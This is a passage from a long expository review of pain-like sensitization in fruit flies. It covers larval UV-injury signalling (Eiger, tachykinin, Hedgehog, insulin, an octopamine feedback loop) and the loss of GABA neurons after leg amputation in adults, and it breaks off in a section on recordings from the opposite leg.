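# Lasting pain sensitivity and emotion-like states in fruit flies

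## Nociception, pain, emotion and feeling in a fruit fly

Biologists have bred the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* in laboratories for more than a century. Neuroscientists use it to study how a nervous system detects harm and how an animal's condition affects its behavior, because its nervous system is small and genetic methods let them alter one type of nerve cell without altering the others. Two findings from adult flies have drawn comparisons with chronic pain and emotion. After losing a leg, a fly is oversensitive to heat for weeks. A fly that sees a shadow pass overhead several times stays agitated after the shadows stop.

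In *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization*, Khuong, Wang and colleagues (2019) amputated the right middle leg of young adult flies and found that three weeks later the flies still jumped from a 38 °C surface that intact flies tolerated. Until recently, biologists paid little attention to injury in insects. Walters (2018) explains in *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods* that many assumed insects have only rudimentary systems for detecting damage and no states resembling pain, because insects are small, often live briefly and reportedly go on feeding or mating while mortally wounded. Sensitivity that lasts for weeks is hard to reconcile with rudimentary systems. Whether it is also evidence of pain depends on how pain is defined.

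### Pain and nociception

The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), the main scientific body in the field, defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that is "associated with, or resembling that associated with," actual or potential tissue damage. IASP adopted this wording in 2020 on the advice of a 14-member task force. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) explains the task force's reasoning. The previous definition, from 1979, ended with the phrase "or described in terms of such damage", which seemed to imply that only those who can speak can be in pain. The task force wanted a definition that would also fit newborns, people with severe intellectual disabilities and non-human animals. One note attached to the new definition states that a creature unable to communicate may still be in pain. Another, which bears directly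 on flies, reads "Pain cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons."

IASP's *Pain Terms* (2011) defines nociception as the nervous system's encoding of noxious stimuli, meaning stimuli that damage normal tissue or threaten to. The results may include a rise in blood pressure, a reflex withdrawal or a more elaborate defensive act, none of which implies a sensation of pain. A fly that jumps off a hot plate therefore shows nociception, but the jump does not establish whether the fly feels pain.

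Raja and colleagues also report a criticism that Peter Singer, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea sent to the task force. The three philosophers argued that the 1979 definition confused what it is to be in pain with how anyone can tell that someone is in pain. This confusion does little harm with adult humans, who can say whether they are in pain, but it does a good deal with flies, because behaviour and nerve recordings are the only evidence available. Boivin, Zhu and Ohyama (2023), in *Nociception in fruit fly larvae*, write that until someone develops a method for assessing subjective pain in animals, it will remain hard to say whether pain and nociception are distinct in them as they are in people.

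Prokhorenko and Smyth (2026), in *Astrocyte store-operated calcium entry is required for centrally mediated neuropathic pain*, state that healthy flies perceive 42 °C as painful and that 38 °C is below their pain threshold. They counted jumps. The counts are good evidence about when flies escape from heat, but they do not show that the flies find it painful.

### Sensitization, allodynia and hyperalgesia on one curve

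Khuong and colleagues measured how often flies jumped at different surface temperatures. They put ten flies at a time into a flat chamber, 3 mm high and 5.5 cm across, on a plate that they held at 25, 30, 35 and 38 °C for two minutes each and then at 42 °C for one minute. Intact flies hardly jumped at any temperature up to 38 °C, but at 42 °C each fly jumped about three times a minute.

Nociceptive sensitization is an increase in the response after an injury or repeated stimulation, and it appears on this graph as a shift of the curve upwards or to the left. Allodynia is a rise in the flat part of the curve, where an animal now escapes from a temperature that is normally harmless. Hyperalgesia is a rise in the steep part, where an animal responds more strongly to heat that was already noxious. The amputated flies jumped more at 38 °C but not significantly more at 42 °C, so Khuong and colleagues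 reported allodynia without hyperalgesia. The evidence against hyperalgesia comes from a single temperature, and higher ones are difficult to use because flies on a surface of 42 °C or more can die within minutes.

One injury can produce both allodynia and hyperalgesia. In *The insulin receptor regulates the persistence of mechanical nociceptive sensitization*, Wang, Lopez-Bellido and colleagues (2023) poked fly larvae with calibrated filaments. Almost no uninjured larvae rolled over in defence at 200 kilopascals, and about 20% did at 462 kilopascals. Four hours after ultraviolet light had damaged their skin, more larvae rolled at both pressures. The increase at 200 kilopascals is allodynia and the increase at 462 kilopascals is hyperalgesia, though a single leftward shift of the curve relating pressure to rolling could account for both.

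These words have narrower clinical meanings. IASP defines allodynia as pain from a stimulus that does not normally provoke pain, and hyperalgesia as increased pain from a stimulus that does. Both definitions suit patients who can report what they feel. Fly researchers apply the terms to behaviour, so in a fly "allodynia" can only mean a protective response to a normally harmless stimulus. They also use "sensitization" for behaviour, whereas IASP uses it for a change in neurons, which an investigator can establish only by controlling the stimulus and measuring the neural response. A shift in the curve of jumps suggests such a change but does not show where in the nervous system it occurred.

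The change behind lasting sensitivity could be in the sensory neurons or in the central nervous system. In peripheral sensitization, the sensory neurons start to fire at a lower temperature, or fire more at the same one, and the rest of the nervous system receives a stronger signal. In central sensitization, the signal from the skin stays the same but neurons in the central nervous system respond to it more. Woolf (2010), in *Central sensitization*, describes this change in mammals as a prolonged but reversible increase in the excitability of neurons and in the strength of their connections. Central disinhibition can have a similar effect, because weak input that inhibitory neurons used to block gets through when their inhibition is lost. A fly with an amputated middle leg stands on the other five, so the heat that makes it jump reaches it through uninjured parts of its body. This suggests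 that either the central nervous system has changed or a change has spread to healthy sensory neurons. Only recordings or targeted manipulation of particular cells can show which has happened.

### Central states and felt affect

A central state is a condition of the central nervous system that stimuli bring about and that in turn changes several behaviours. Hunger is the standard example. Going without food causes it, and it changes how far an animal roams, what it accepts as food and how much danger it tolerates. Felt affect is a pleasant or unpleasant experience, such as the gnawing that a hungry person notices. In people the two usually occur together, but the evidence for them differs in kind. An experimenter can establish a central state by showing that one event changes many later responses, and can then trace the neurons that hold it. These findings neither require that the animal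 feels anything nor rule it out. Biologists call a central state emotion-like when it has some of the general properties that emotions are thought to share across species, such as outlasting its cause. The term describes only how the state behaves, so a claim that the fly feels it needs a further argument.

### The larva and the adult

A fruit fly hatches as a larva, a crawling maggot that feeds for a few days, and becomes a winged adult through metamorphosis. Both forms have a brain in the head and a ventral nerve cord in the trunk. The cord receives signals from the body and sends commands to the muscles, including those of the adult's legs and wings. Biologists commonly compare it to the spinal cord. Boivin and colleagues compared cross-sections of the larval cord and the human spinal cord. In both, each kind of sensory fibre ends in its own territory, apart from the regions that control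 movement. The whole larval central nervous system has about 15,000 neurons, few enough for researchers to map the connections between them from electron microscope images.

The larva's main nociceptive neurons are the class IV neurons, whose branches cover the entire body wall. They fire strongly above 38 °C and respond to heavy pressure, irritant chemicals and intense short-wavelength light, but not to gentle touch. When experimenters silence them, larvae respond poorly to all of these harmful stimuli. The characteristic defence is rolling, a corkscrew turn around the long axis of the body, which larvae also use against parasitic wasps. By one estimate, such wasps parasitize more than 60% of larvae in the wild. Boivin and colleagues summarize measurements showing that larvae roll after a long delay when touched with a probe at 38 to 42 °C and roll at once at 42 to 52 °C. Above 54 °C they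 rarely withdraw at all, so a weak response to extreme heat does not show that the heat is harmless.

Adult flies escape by jumping. Metamorphosis rebuilds most of the sensory system, but class IV neurons survive it and grow new branches over the adult abdomen. Researchers identify these neurons in both larvae and adults by the activity of a gene named *pickpocket*, or *ppk*. In the preprint *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila*, Jones, Sustar and colleagues (2025) counted 30 of these neurons on each adult abdomen and recorded their activity. The cells responded when a 40 °C metal probe touched the abdomen, but showed no consistent response to a 25 °C probe. Pressing or puncturing the abdomen, which excites the same cells in larvae, also had no consistent effect. About 49% of the cells' output connections go to neurons that run up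 to the brain, compared with less than 30% for touch bristles and for the sensors that register leg position.

Khuong and colleagues earlier found *ppk*-expressing neurons along the fly's legs, with fibres running towards the nerve cord and the brain. It is unclear whether these neurons or the ones in the abdomen make a fly jump from a hot plate. The plate heats the feet first, which suggests the leg neurons, but a genetic method that targets cells through *ppk* affects both groups.

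Findings also differ somewhat on how much of the adult's escape depends on the brain. Jones and colleagues removed the heads of flies and stimulated the abdominal neurons with a laser spot about a third of a millimetre wide. The headless flies kicked and groomed the abdomen but never walked in a coordinated way, whereas intact flies ran and jumped. Yet in *A Drosophila model of diabetic neuropathy reveals a role of proteasome activity*, headless flies on a 42 °C plate still jumped or tumbled. A hot plate reaches far more of the body than a small laser spot does, which may fully explain the different results. The disagreement matters for later arguments about feeling, because a movement that a headless body can make is weak evidence about what happens in a brain.

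Khuong and colleagues amputated a leg from seven-day-old flies and tested them for the last time 21 days later. Adult fruit flies commonly live for about two months in the laboratory at 25 °C, though this varies widely with strain and diet, so those 21 days were about a third of an ordinary lifespan.

### Changing, silencing and switching on neurons

Most of the experiments on flies use a two-part genetic system. One part, the driver, makes a yeast protein called Gal4 only in a chosen type of cell. The other part is any gene the experimenter chooses, placed behind a stretch of DNA called UAS. The gene stays inactive until Gal4 binds to the UAS. Researchers cross a strain carrying one part with a strain carrying the other, and in the offspring the added gene works only in the chosen cells. Strains with only one part serve as controls. Wang and colleagues, for example, checked that larvae with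 only the driver, or only the added gene, responded normally to being poked.

The added gene can be one that reduces the activity of another gene. In RNA interference, the cell makes an RNA that causes it to destroy the messenger RNA of a target gene. Prokhorenko and Smyth used this method to reduce the heat-sensitive channel TrpA1 only in *ppk*-expressing neurons, and uninjured flies stopped jumping at 42 °C, so the jumping depends on heat detection in those neurons. The reduction is seldom complete. In the same work, the method lowered the messenger RNA of two other genes, *Stim* and *Orai*, by 72% and 80%. A normal response after a partial reduction would not prove that a gene is unimportant.

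To silence a neuron, researchers can make it produce tetanus toxin. The toxin cuts a protein that the neuron needs to release its chemical signals, so the cell still detects heat but cannot pass the signal on. When Khuong and colleagues put the toxin into *ppk*-expressing neurons, the flies no longer tried to escape from heat, though they moved about much as usual. An inactive version of the toxin, used as a control, did not have this effect. However, *ppk* is already active in the larva, so some of these neurons may have been silent for most of the animal's development.

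Jones and colleagues used red light to switch on chosen neurons. They put Chrimson into these cells, a channel protein that opens under red light and lets in charged particles, which makes the cell fire. They fed the flies retinal, a compound that Chrimson needs to respond to light, and released them into a round arena 10 cm across with two of its four quarters lit red. They scored each fly +1 whenever it was in a lit quarter and −1 whenever it was in a dark one, so an average near −1 meant that the fly avoided the light almost completely. Flies with Chrimson in the abdominal neurons jumped, ran and kept away from the lit quarters, and went on avoiding them for at least 30 seconds after the light went off. Activating most other classes of touch and position sensor produced only brief effects such as grooming or pausing.

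Silencing a set of neurons shows whether a behaviour needs them, and activating them shows whether they are enough to produce it. Boivin and colleagues warn that neither method reproduces natural conditions. Light can make a whole population of neurons fire at once, whereas a real injury excites only a local few, and the neurons may fire at a rate that no natural stimulus would cause. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they activated the neurons that carry the signal to the brain but did not silence them, so they do not yet know whether a fly needs those neurons to escape from real heat.

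## Short-term sensitization in larvae

After its skin is damaged, a fruit fly larva is oversensitive to heat and pressure for hours or days. Much of the change occurs in the class IV neurons, so it is largely peripheral sensitization. Signals from the skin and other neurons cause it, and insulin helps end it.

### Ultraviolet damage and Eiger

Babcock, Landry and Galko (2009), in *Cytokine signaling mediates UV-induced nociceptive sensitization in Drosophila larvae*, introduced the standard way of injuring larvae, exposure to ultraviolet light. An experimenter anaesthetizes a larva with ether early in its third and last stage, exposes it to light with a wavelength of 254 nanometres for about five seconds, and returns it to its food. The usual dose damages the skin but kills no larvae. The injury is not a model of sunburn, because sunlight of this wavelength does not reach the ground.

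Some hours later the experimenter touches the larva's back with a metal probe at a fixed temperature and times how long it takes to roll, up to 20 seconds. At 38 °C, uninjured larvae respond only as they would to a light touch. A day after the ultraviolet light, about 70% of larvae roll at this temperature, which is allodynia. Experimenters test for hyperalgesia with a hotter probe. In *Drosophila Insulin receptor regulates the persistence of injury-induced nociceptive sensitization* (2018), a 43 °C probe made injured larvae roll more readily than uninjured ones 8 hours after injury, but not after 24. Allodynia to heat therefore outlasts hyperalgesia to heat. It also outlasts oversensitivity to pressure, which Wang and colleagues found had almost gone by 24 hours.

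Babcock and colleagues traced the heat allodynia to a signal from the skin. In mammals, tumour necrosis factor (TNF), a protein involved in inflammation, makes nociceptors more sensitive. Flies have a related protein, Eiger, which skin cells release after ultraviolet damage. Eiger binds to a receptor named Wengen on the class IV neurons. Larvae need both Eiger and Wengen to develop allodynia.

In *Drosophila caspase activity is required independently of apoptosis to produce active TNF/Eiger*, Jo, Im and colleagues (2017) found that skin cells can produce the Eiger without dying, though dying cells had seemed to be its source. Ultraviolet light kills skin cells through a controlled process in which an enzyme called Dronc activates two others, Drice and Dcp-1, that break the cell down. Larvae without Drice and Dcp-1 still developed allodynia even though their skin cells survived, but larvae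 without Dronc did not develop it. A dose of 8 millijoules per square centimetre, instead of the usual 20, killed no skin cells but still caused a weaker allodynia.

Dronc appears to help turn Eiger into an active signal. Eiger starts out anchored in the cell's outer membrane, and cells can convert it into a soluble form. When Jo and colleagues made the skin of undamaged larvae produce soluble Eiger, the larvae rolled at 38 °C, even if the skin had little Dronc. The anchored form had no strong effect. Soluble Eiger from blood cells or fat tissue did not cause allodynia, so the neurons seem to respond only to Eiger produced nearby.

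Inside the class IV neuron, Eiger triggers a chain of reactions that changes which genes are active. Jo and colleagues forced these neurons to make their own Eiger and found 49 genes that were more than twice as active as normal. One of them, *E(z)*, affects how the cell packs its DNA, and reducing it weakened the allodynia. In injured larvae, soluble Eiger peaked 8 to 16 hours after the ultraviolet light, and this delay may be why allodynia is strong a full day after the injury.

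### Tachykinin and Hedgehog

Im, Takle and colleagues (2015), in *Tachykinin acts upstream of autocrine Hedgehog signaling during nociceptive sensitization in Drosophila*, measured how far the injury lowers the heat threshold of the class IV neurons. They opened larvae, laid them flat and recorded the neurons' electrical impulses while slowly warming the surrounding fluid. The firing rate began to rise at about 39 °C in undamaged larvae and at 31 °C in larvae exposed to ultraviolet light a day earlier. This accounts for the behaviour at 38 °C, which is slightly too cool to make a normal class IV neuron fire faster but well above the threshold of a sensitized one.

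The neurons need a second signal, tachykinin, for this shift. Tachykinin is a small protein released by neurons and related to substance P, which affects nociception in mammals. When Im and colleagues used RNA interference to reduce tachykinin in all neurons, the share of injured larvae that rolled at 38 °C fell from 70% to about 20%. Uninjured larvae still responded normally at 45 and 48 °C. Reducing tachykinin only in the class IV neurons had no effect, so it must come from other cells, probably neurons in the brain whose fibres run beside those of the class IV neurons in the nerve cord.

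The tachykinin receptor, however, has to be in the class IV neurons. When these cells had too little of it, ultraviolet light hardly changed their firing and the larvae showed much less allodynia. When the cells had extra receptors, even undamaged larvae rolled at temperatures above 34 °C. The nociceptors themselves become more sensitive, but this depends on a signal from the central nervous system. How skin damage makes distant neurons release tachykinin is unknown.

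Tachykinin works through a third protein, Hedgehog, best known for its role in laying out the embryo's body. Im and colleagues summarize 2011 experiments from the same laboratory showing that class IV neurons need the Hedgehog pathway for both allodynia and hyperalgesia after ultraviolet damage. Switching on the pathway in undamaged larvae causes allodynia through the heat-sensitive channel Painless and hyperalgesia through another heat-sensitive channel, TrpA1.

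Im and colleagues tested which signal comes first by switching on one pathway while blocking the other. Larvae with extra tachykinin receptors rolled at 38 °C without any injury, but not if the Hedgehog pathway in their class IV neurons was blocked. When the Hedgehog pathway was permanently on, reducing the tachykinin receptor made no difference. Tachykinin must therefore act before Hedgehog. The class IV neurons seem to make the Hedgehog themselves, because it built up inside them after ultraviolet light when Im and colleagues reduced a protein that cells need to release it. This evidence is indirect, since none of the available tools for reducing Hedgehog itself worked well. Eiger acts separately, since extra Eiger still caused allodynia in larvae with fewer tachykinin receptors.

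Babcock and Galko asked whether allodynia and hyperalgesia, which almost always occur together, have separate mechanisms. On this evidence, the mechanisms are partly separate. Eiger and tachykinin contribute to allodynia, while Hedgehog contributes to both but acts through a different channel for each. Im and colleagues tested injured larvae only at 38 °C, so tachykinin may also contribute to hyperalgesia. That would make sense if tachykinin acts through Hedgehog.

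The protein Duox, which makes reactive oxygen compounds, is also involved. In *Duox mediates ultraviolet injury-induced nociceptive sensitization in Drosophila larvae*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2018) studied larvae with one defective copy of the *duox* gene. These larvae responded normally before injury, but ultraviolet light sensitized them less to heat and pressure than it did other larvae.

### How insulin ends sensitization

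Injured larvae need the insulin receptor in their sensory neurons to recover on time. In the 2018 experiments, larvae with a weakened insulin receptor rolled about as often as others at 43 °C before the injury and showed normal hyperalgesia 8 hours after it. They were still oversensitive after 24 hours, when other larvae had recovered. Reducing the receptor in the sensory neurons, but not in muscle, fat or blood cells, delayed recovery, and the oversensitivity worsened through the third larval stage. Two treatments that imitate diabetes, silencing the cells that make insulin and feeding larvae a high-sugar diet, also delayed recovery.

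The opposite change, an insulin receptor that was always active in the sensory neurons, weakened sensitization. Larvae with this receptor responded normally to the probe when uninjured, but eight hours after ultraviolet light they rolled less than uninjured larvae normally do. Insulin signalling therefore seems to counteract sensitization without dulling nociception in general. Putting a working receptor back into only the sensory neurons of mutant larvae restored their recovery.

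A fluorescent marker of calcium, which rises inside active neurons, gave similar results. A day after the injury, class IV neurons with less insulin receptor showed more calcium than normal ones when the probe touched the skin. Even the 43 °C probe did not raise the signal significantly in normal larvae, so the marker was not very sensitive. It is also unclear when insulin signalling begins to act after an injury, but it is probably after sensitivity peaks at 8 hours, because larvae with a weakened receptor still reach a normal peak.

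Wang and colleagues found the same delay in recovery from oversensitivity to pressure. A day after the injury, larvae with a weakened insulin receptor still showed both allodynia and hyperalgesia when poked. To test whether the receptor has the same role in mice, Wang and colleagues removed its gene from the nociceptors and injected an inflammatory substance into a hind paw. The mice's oversensitivity to heat faded at the usual rate. Their oversensitivity to pressure lasted longer than normal only in females, which were still more sensitive than control mice two weeks after the injection. The pressure tests included 32 females but only 11 males, so they could have missed a modest effect in males. The mice had normal weight and blood sugar, so a general metabolic disturbance is unlikely to have delayed their recovery.

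### A feedback loop through octopamine

A nociceptor can also become more sensitive without tissue damage, by firing repeatedly. In *A positive feedback loop between sensory and octopaminergic neurons underlies nociceptive plasticity*, Boivin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Chrimson and red light to make the class IV neurons of larvae fire. They gave a five-second pulse every five minutes for five days, from the embryo to the late third larval stage, for a total of about two hours of light. They then shone red light on the larvae for 30 seconds and counted how many rolled. Of the larvae that had received the pulses, 98% rolled, compared with 42% of those raised in the dark. The pulsed larvae also started rolling after 0.67 seconds on average instead of 4.30, and rolled for 10.1 seconds instead of 2.7.

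This test used the same light as the pulses, so the pulses might have changed only the larvae's response to light. Boivin and colleagues therefore also tested larvae with pressure and acid, after giving them pulses during the last day before the test. A force of 20 millinewtons made 14% of the pulsed larvae roll but none of the others. At 60 millinewtons, 64% of the pulsed larvae and 20% of the others rolled. Across the range of forces, pulsed larvae needed less force to respond at the same rate. In response to light, calcium in the class IV neurons rose two to three times as much in pulsed larvae as in the others, but the shape of the neurons' branches did not change significantly.

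The effect continued after the pulses ended. Boivin and colleagues gave some larvae pulses for a single day at different ages and tested all of them 120 hours after the eggs were laid. Pulses during the third stage had the strongest effect, but larvae that received them only during the second stage, which ended about two days before the test, were still more likely to roll and started rolling sooner.

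Boivin and colleagues explain the change by a loop between the class IV neurons and a group of neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the ventral unpaired median (VUM) neurons. VUM neurons release octopamine, which in insects plays a role similar to that of noradrenaline in mammals. The loop has four steps:

1. A harmful stimulus makes the class IV neurons fire, and they excite the VUM neurons.
2. The VUM neurons release octopamine onto the ends of the class IV neurons in the nerve cord.
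3. The octopamine binds to a receptor on the class IV neurons called OAMB.
4. The class IV neurons respond more strongly to the next stimulus, and so excite the VUM neurons more.

The evidence for the OAMB receptor's role is strong. With RNA interference against OAMB in the class IV neurons, 36% of pulsed larvae rolled in one strain and 12% in another, compared with 95% of pulsed larvae without the interference. The interference had little effect on larvae that had never received pulses. Other experiments support the remaining steps. After pulses, activating the class IV neurons raised calcium in the VUM neurons more than three times as much as it had before them, and more octopamine reached the class IV neurons. Activating the VUM neurons for a day, without activating the class IV neurons directly, made larvae roll more when poked, but activating the octopamine neurons in the brain did not.

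Octopamine does not explain the whole effect, so other signals must contribute. When Boivin and colleagues silenced the octopamine neurons during the pulses, 59% of larvae rolled in the later test, compared with 86% and 89% in two control strains. Among larvae of the same strain that had received no pulses, 45% rolled. Silencing these neurons also did not shorten the time larvae spent rolling.

### Why a loop can hold a raised sensitivity

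Positive feedback can make a change last because the change helps to renew itself. Suppose that *x* is the rise in a nociceptor's sensitivity above normal. Without feedback, it fades at a rate of *x*/τ, where τ is a constant that sets how long fading takes. This is a leaky integrator, a quantity that adds up its input and decays over time. Now suppose that the octopamine adds to the sensitivity at a rate of *gx*/τ, where *g* is the strength of the feedback. Once the input stops, the sensitivity changes at the rate

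d*x*/d*t* = −(1 − *g*)*x*/τ.

If *g* is 0.9, the raised sensitivity takes ten times as long to fade. If *g* is 1, it does not fade. If *g* is greater than 1, it grows without any input until something limits it, such as a shortage of free receptors.

This calculation shows only what a loop could do, because Boivin and colleagues did not measure *g*. A loop would also have difficulty sustaining itself through continuous firing, since class IV neurons fire much less when nothing harmful is happening. The raised sensitivity could instead persist through changes in the loop's receptors and connections. In dorsal class IV neurons, a marker of the OAMB gene's activity rose from 0.12 to 0.40 (relative to a reference stain) after the pulses. With more receptors and a stronger link to the VUM neurons, each later stimulus would have a larger effect and could renew these changes.

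It is less clear whether the loop keeps sensitivity high after the pulses stop. The RNA interference acted for much of the larva's development, and the octopamine neurons were silenced during the pulses. These experiments show that larvae need octopamine signalling to become fully sensitized, but not that they need it to stay sensitized. Silencing the octopamine neurons only after the last pulse would test this directly.

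### Habituation in the same neurons

Repeated stimulation can also have the opposite effect, habituation, in which the response decreases. Boivin and colleagues kept the pulses five seconds long and varied only the interval between them.

| Interval between pulses | Larvae that rolled in the later test |
|---|---|
| No pulses | 53% |
| 15 seconds | 21% |
| 30 seconds | 35% |
| 1 minute | 47% |
| 3 minutes | 98% |
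| 5 minutes | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 75% |

Larvae became less likely to roll after pulses every 15 or 30 seconds, and more likely to roll after pulses at least three minutes apart. Without pulses, 53% of larvae rolled in this experiment and 42% in the first, so the figures are best compared within one experiment. Larvae given a pulse every 15 seconds also received 20 times as much light in total as those given one every five minutes, so the experiment does not show whether spacing or total light matters more.

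The evidence is against the explanation that frequent pulses exhaust the octopamine neurons and stop the loop from working. After frequent pulses, the VUM neurons took longer to reach their peak activity, but the peak was about as high as normal. When Boivin and colleagues stimulated the octopamine neurons directly at a high frequency, larvae responded more to acid, whereas stimulating the class IV neurons at a high frequency made larvae respond much less.

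Habituation therefore probably has its own mechanism, which can outweigh the octopamine loop. Boivin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which continuous chemical stimulation of the class IV neurons caused habituation that depended on serotonin. They suggest that octopamine neurons respond best to occasional stimulation and serotonin neurons to continuous stimulation, but they call their evidence preliminary. If so, a larva becomes more alert to brief, scattered threats but stops overreacting to one it cannot escape.

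### What larvae cannot show

The larval stage is too short to show whether sensitivity can last for weeks after the skin has healed. Experimenters usually apply the ultraviolet light early in the third stage, and the larva becomes a pupa within a few days. *Drosophila as a Model to Study the Mechanism of Nociception* (2022) discusses the ultraviolet experiments under the heading of chronic pain, which it describes as persisting after healing is complete. Normal larvae recover from the heat hyperalgesia within a day. Larvae with a weakened insulin receptor stay oversensitive for longer, but the last test in the 2018 insulin experiments came 42 hours after the injury.

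Following the same animal into adulthood would not easily solve the problem. Pupae cannot roll and adults jump instead, so there is no single response to compare across these stages. Experiments that injure adults avoid this difficulty. In those experiments, the lasting sensitivity involves a loss of inhibitory neurons in the ventral nerve cord.

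## Lasting heat sensitivity after nerve injury in adult flies

Adult flies live long enough that researchers can injure them and test them again weeks later. Khuong and colleagues, working in Sydney, cut off a leg, which also severs the nerve inside it. They traced the heat sensitivity that followed to central disinhibition, in which inhibitory neurons in the ventral nerve cord die and weak signals from the skin then get through. A second laboratory, in Maryland, has since reproduced the heat sensitivity and the loss of inhibition, and found that non-neuronal cells also play a part.

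### The amputation experiment

Khuong and colleagues cut through the femur, the long upper segment of the leg. They tested flies on the hot plate 1, 2, 5, 7, 14 or 21 days later, after chilling them briefly on ice to get them into the chamber. Each condition had nine groups of ten flies. They filmed the flies and counted jumps by eye, without knowing which flies had lost a leg.

At 38 °C, the injured flies jumped no more than intact ones during the first two days. A difference appeared on day 5, peaked by day 7 and was still there on day 21. This delay suggests the flies were not simply reacting to an open wound, since that effect should have been strongest at the start. At 42 °C, injury made no significant difference.

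The 38 °C plate is only slightly too cool to harm flies. *TrpA1 Regulates Thermal Nociception in Drosophila* reports that temperatures above 40 °C quickly incapacitated flies and killed them if exposure lasted more than two minutes, while flies below 39 °C were still active after ten minutes. A fly that escapes at 38 °C is therefore reacting to a temperature a degree or two below the harmful range.

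Khuong and colleagues also checked whether amputation had made the flies more active in general. Seven days after the injury, amputated flies walked at the same speed as intact ones. A cold plate slowed flies down and then anaesthetized them until they warmed up again, without making them jump.

The heat-sensitive channels TrpA1 and Painless, which intact flies need to escape at 42 °C, are also necessary for allodynia, the response at 38 °C after injury. Mutants lacking either channel showed no allodynia. Reducing TrpA1 only in the *ppk*-expressing sensory neurons abolished it, and restoring TrpA1 to only those neurons in mutant flies brought it back. Injured flies at 38 °C thus use the same heat detector as intact flies at 42 °C, but these results do not show what the injury changed.

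### From severed nerve to lost inhibition

Khuong and colleagues found a loss of neurons that release GABA, the main inhibitory nerve signal in both insects and mammals. The *ppk*-expressing neurons run from the leg into the nerve cord, where their fibres end close to these GABA neurons. Khuong and colleagues propose that the severed sensory neurons overexcite the GABA neurons and kill them.

The process begins in the stump. Over the week after amputation, the remaining branches of the *ppk*-expressing neurons gradually degenerated, at about the same rate as the allodynia developed. Severed sensory neurons in mammals degenerate in a similar way.

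These sensory neurons excite other cells with acetylcholine. When Khuong and colleagues reduced the enzyme that makes acetylcholine in the *ppk*-expressing neurons, flies responded less to heat. Reducing a protein that neurons need to release glutamate, another common signal, did not have this effect. They then reduced the components of acetylcholine receptors in the GABA neurons one at a time, and found that these neurons needed a component called nAChRα1 to die after the amputation. Death caused by too much excitation is called excitotoxicity.

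To learn what happens inside the GABA neurons, Khuong and colleagues searched the whole genome for genes that make neurons vulnerable to nicotine, which acts on the same kind of receptor and is toxic in large amounts. They found hundreds of candidates and tested the strongest in amputated flies, where *twist* was necessary for the loss of GABA neurons. The Twist protein controls the activity of other genes and is best known for helping to set up the difference between back and belly in the embryo. GABA neurons contained very little Twist in uninjured flies and much more after amputation.

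Further experiments showed the order of these events. With less nAChRα1 in the GABA neurons, Twist did not rise after amputation, so the receptor acts before Twist. With less Twist, caspases did not become active. Caspases are the enzyme family that includes Dronc, Drice and Dcp-1, and they kill the GABA neurons. The steps between Twist and the caspases are unknown.

Seven days after the amputation, staining for GABA had fallen by about 40% in the part of the nerve cord that serves the middle legs. The loss was similar on both sides of the cord and greatest near the midline. Staining fell less in the neighbouring parts that serve the front and hind legs, and it did not fall in the brain.

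Staining alone cannot distinguish a dead neuron from one that has stopped making GABA, so Khuong and colleagues also labelled the nuclei of GABA neurons with a fluorescent protein. They counted about 40% fewer labelled nuclei after injury. The label depends on a gene that GABA neurons use to make GABA, so it could also fade in a living cell. However, more of the labelled cells contained active caspase after injury, and blocking caspases prevented the loss, so cell death is the most likely explanation.

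The GABA neurons have no cell bodies or fibres in the leg, so the amputation cannot have damaged them directly. Their death depends on signals from the sensory neurons. When Khuong and colleagues used tetanus toxin to stop the *ppk*-expressing neurons from signalling, amputation no longer reduced GABA in the nerve cord.

That experiment does not show that the fatal signal comes from the stump, because the toxin silenced *ppk*-expressing neurons throughout the body, including those in the other five legs and the abdominal ones that Jones and colleagues studied. Khuong and colleagues also did not measure acetylcholine in the nerve cord or record from the severed neurons, so they inferred the excess of acetylcholine from the genetic experiments.

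### Preventing the loss, and imitating it

If the loss of GABA neurons causes the allodynia, flies that keep these neurons should not develop it. Khuong and colleagues kept the neurons alive in three ways, each time altering only the GABA neurons:

- They added p35, a viral protein that blocks caspases.
- They reduced the receptor component nAChRα1.
- They reduced Twist.

With each method, the GABA neurons survived the amputation and the flies tolerated 38 °C about as well as intact flies do. In uninjured flies, p35 did not change the amount of GABA staining, so it had not given the flies extra inhibitory neurons before the amputation. Control strains that carried the p35 gene but did not switch it on developed allodynia as usual. Since the three methods act on different molecules, a side effect of any one of them is unlikely to explain the result.

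The flies with p35 had lost the same leg but did not jump more. This suggests that the other flies did not jump more just because having five legs made them stand unevenly or hold their bodies closer to the plate, and so receive more heat.

Khuong and colleagues tested whether a loss of inhibition is enough to cause allodynia by reducing GABA receptors in the *ppk*-expressing neurons of uninjured flies. Reducing either receptor protein, GABA-B-R2 or Rdl, made these flies jump at 38 °C. Intact flies therefore seem to tolerate this temperature partly because GABA inhibits their nociceptors.

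This treatment imitates only part of the injury, because it stops one group of sensory neurons from detecting GABA, while amputation removes GABA neurons that may inhibit many other cells too. The RNA interference also began before adulthood, so the developing nervous system may have adjusted to it. Silencing the GABA neurons of the nerve cord in otherwise intact adults would imitate the injury more closely.

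It is also unclear where in the circuit the lost neurons normally act. The receptor experiments suggest that GABA acts on the *ppk*-expressing neurons themselves, before their signal reaches the next cell. But Jones and colleagues traced the connections of the abdominal *ppk*-expressing neurons in electron microscope images and found that these cells receive mostly excitatory input. Neurons that sense leg position, by contrast, receive a good deal of inhibition at their endings. The *ppk*-expressing neurons of the leg may be wired more like these position sensors, or a small amount of inhibition may have a large effect. Jones and colleagues did not trace the leg neurons or study injured flies.

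Khuong and colleagues chose the GABA neurons because of earlier work on mammals. In rodents, some nerve injuries weaken GABA signalling in the spinal cord, and a caspase inhibitor can prevent the death of inhibitory neurons and reduce the animals' hypersensitivity. Transplanting GABA neurons into the spinal cords of injured mice can reverse their hypersensitivity to touch. The fly experiments add control over cell type, because p35 worked only in the GABA neurons, whereas a drug that blocks caspases acts on every cell it reaches.

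### Recordings from the opposite leg

To find out whether the injury had changed the escape circuit as well as the behaviour, Khuong and colleagues stimulated a leg electrically and recorded the response of a flight muscle in the thorax, which they treated as the last stage of the circuit. Stimulating the middle leg of intact flies produced a strong response, but stimulating the stump of an amputated leg produced none, which fits with the degeneration of its sensory neurons.

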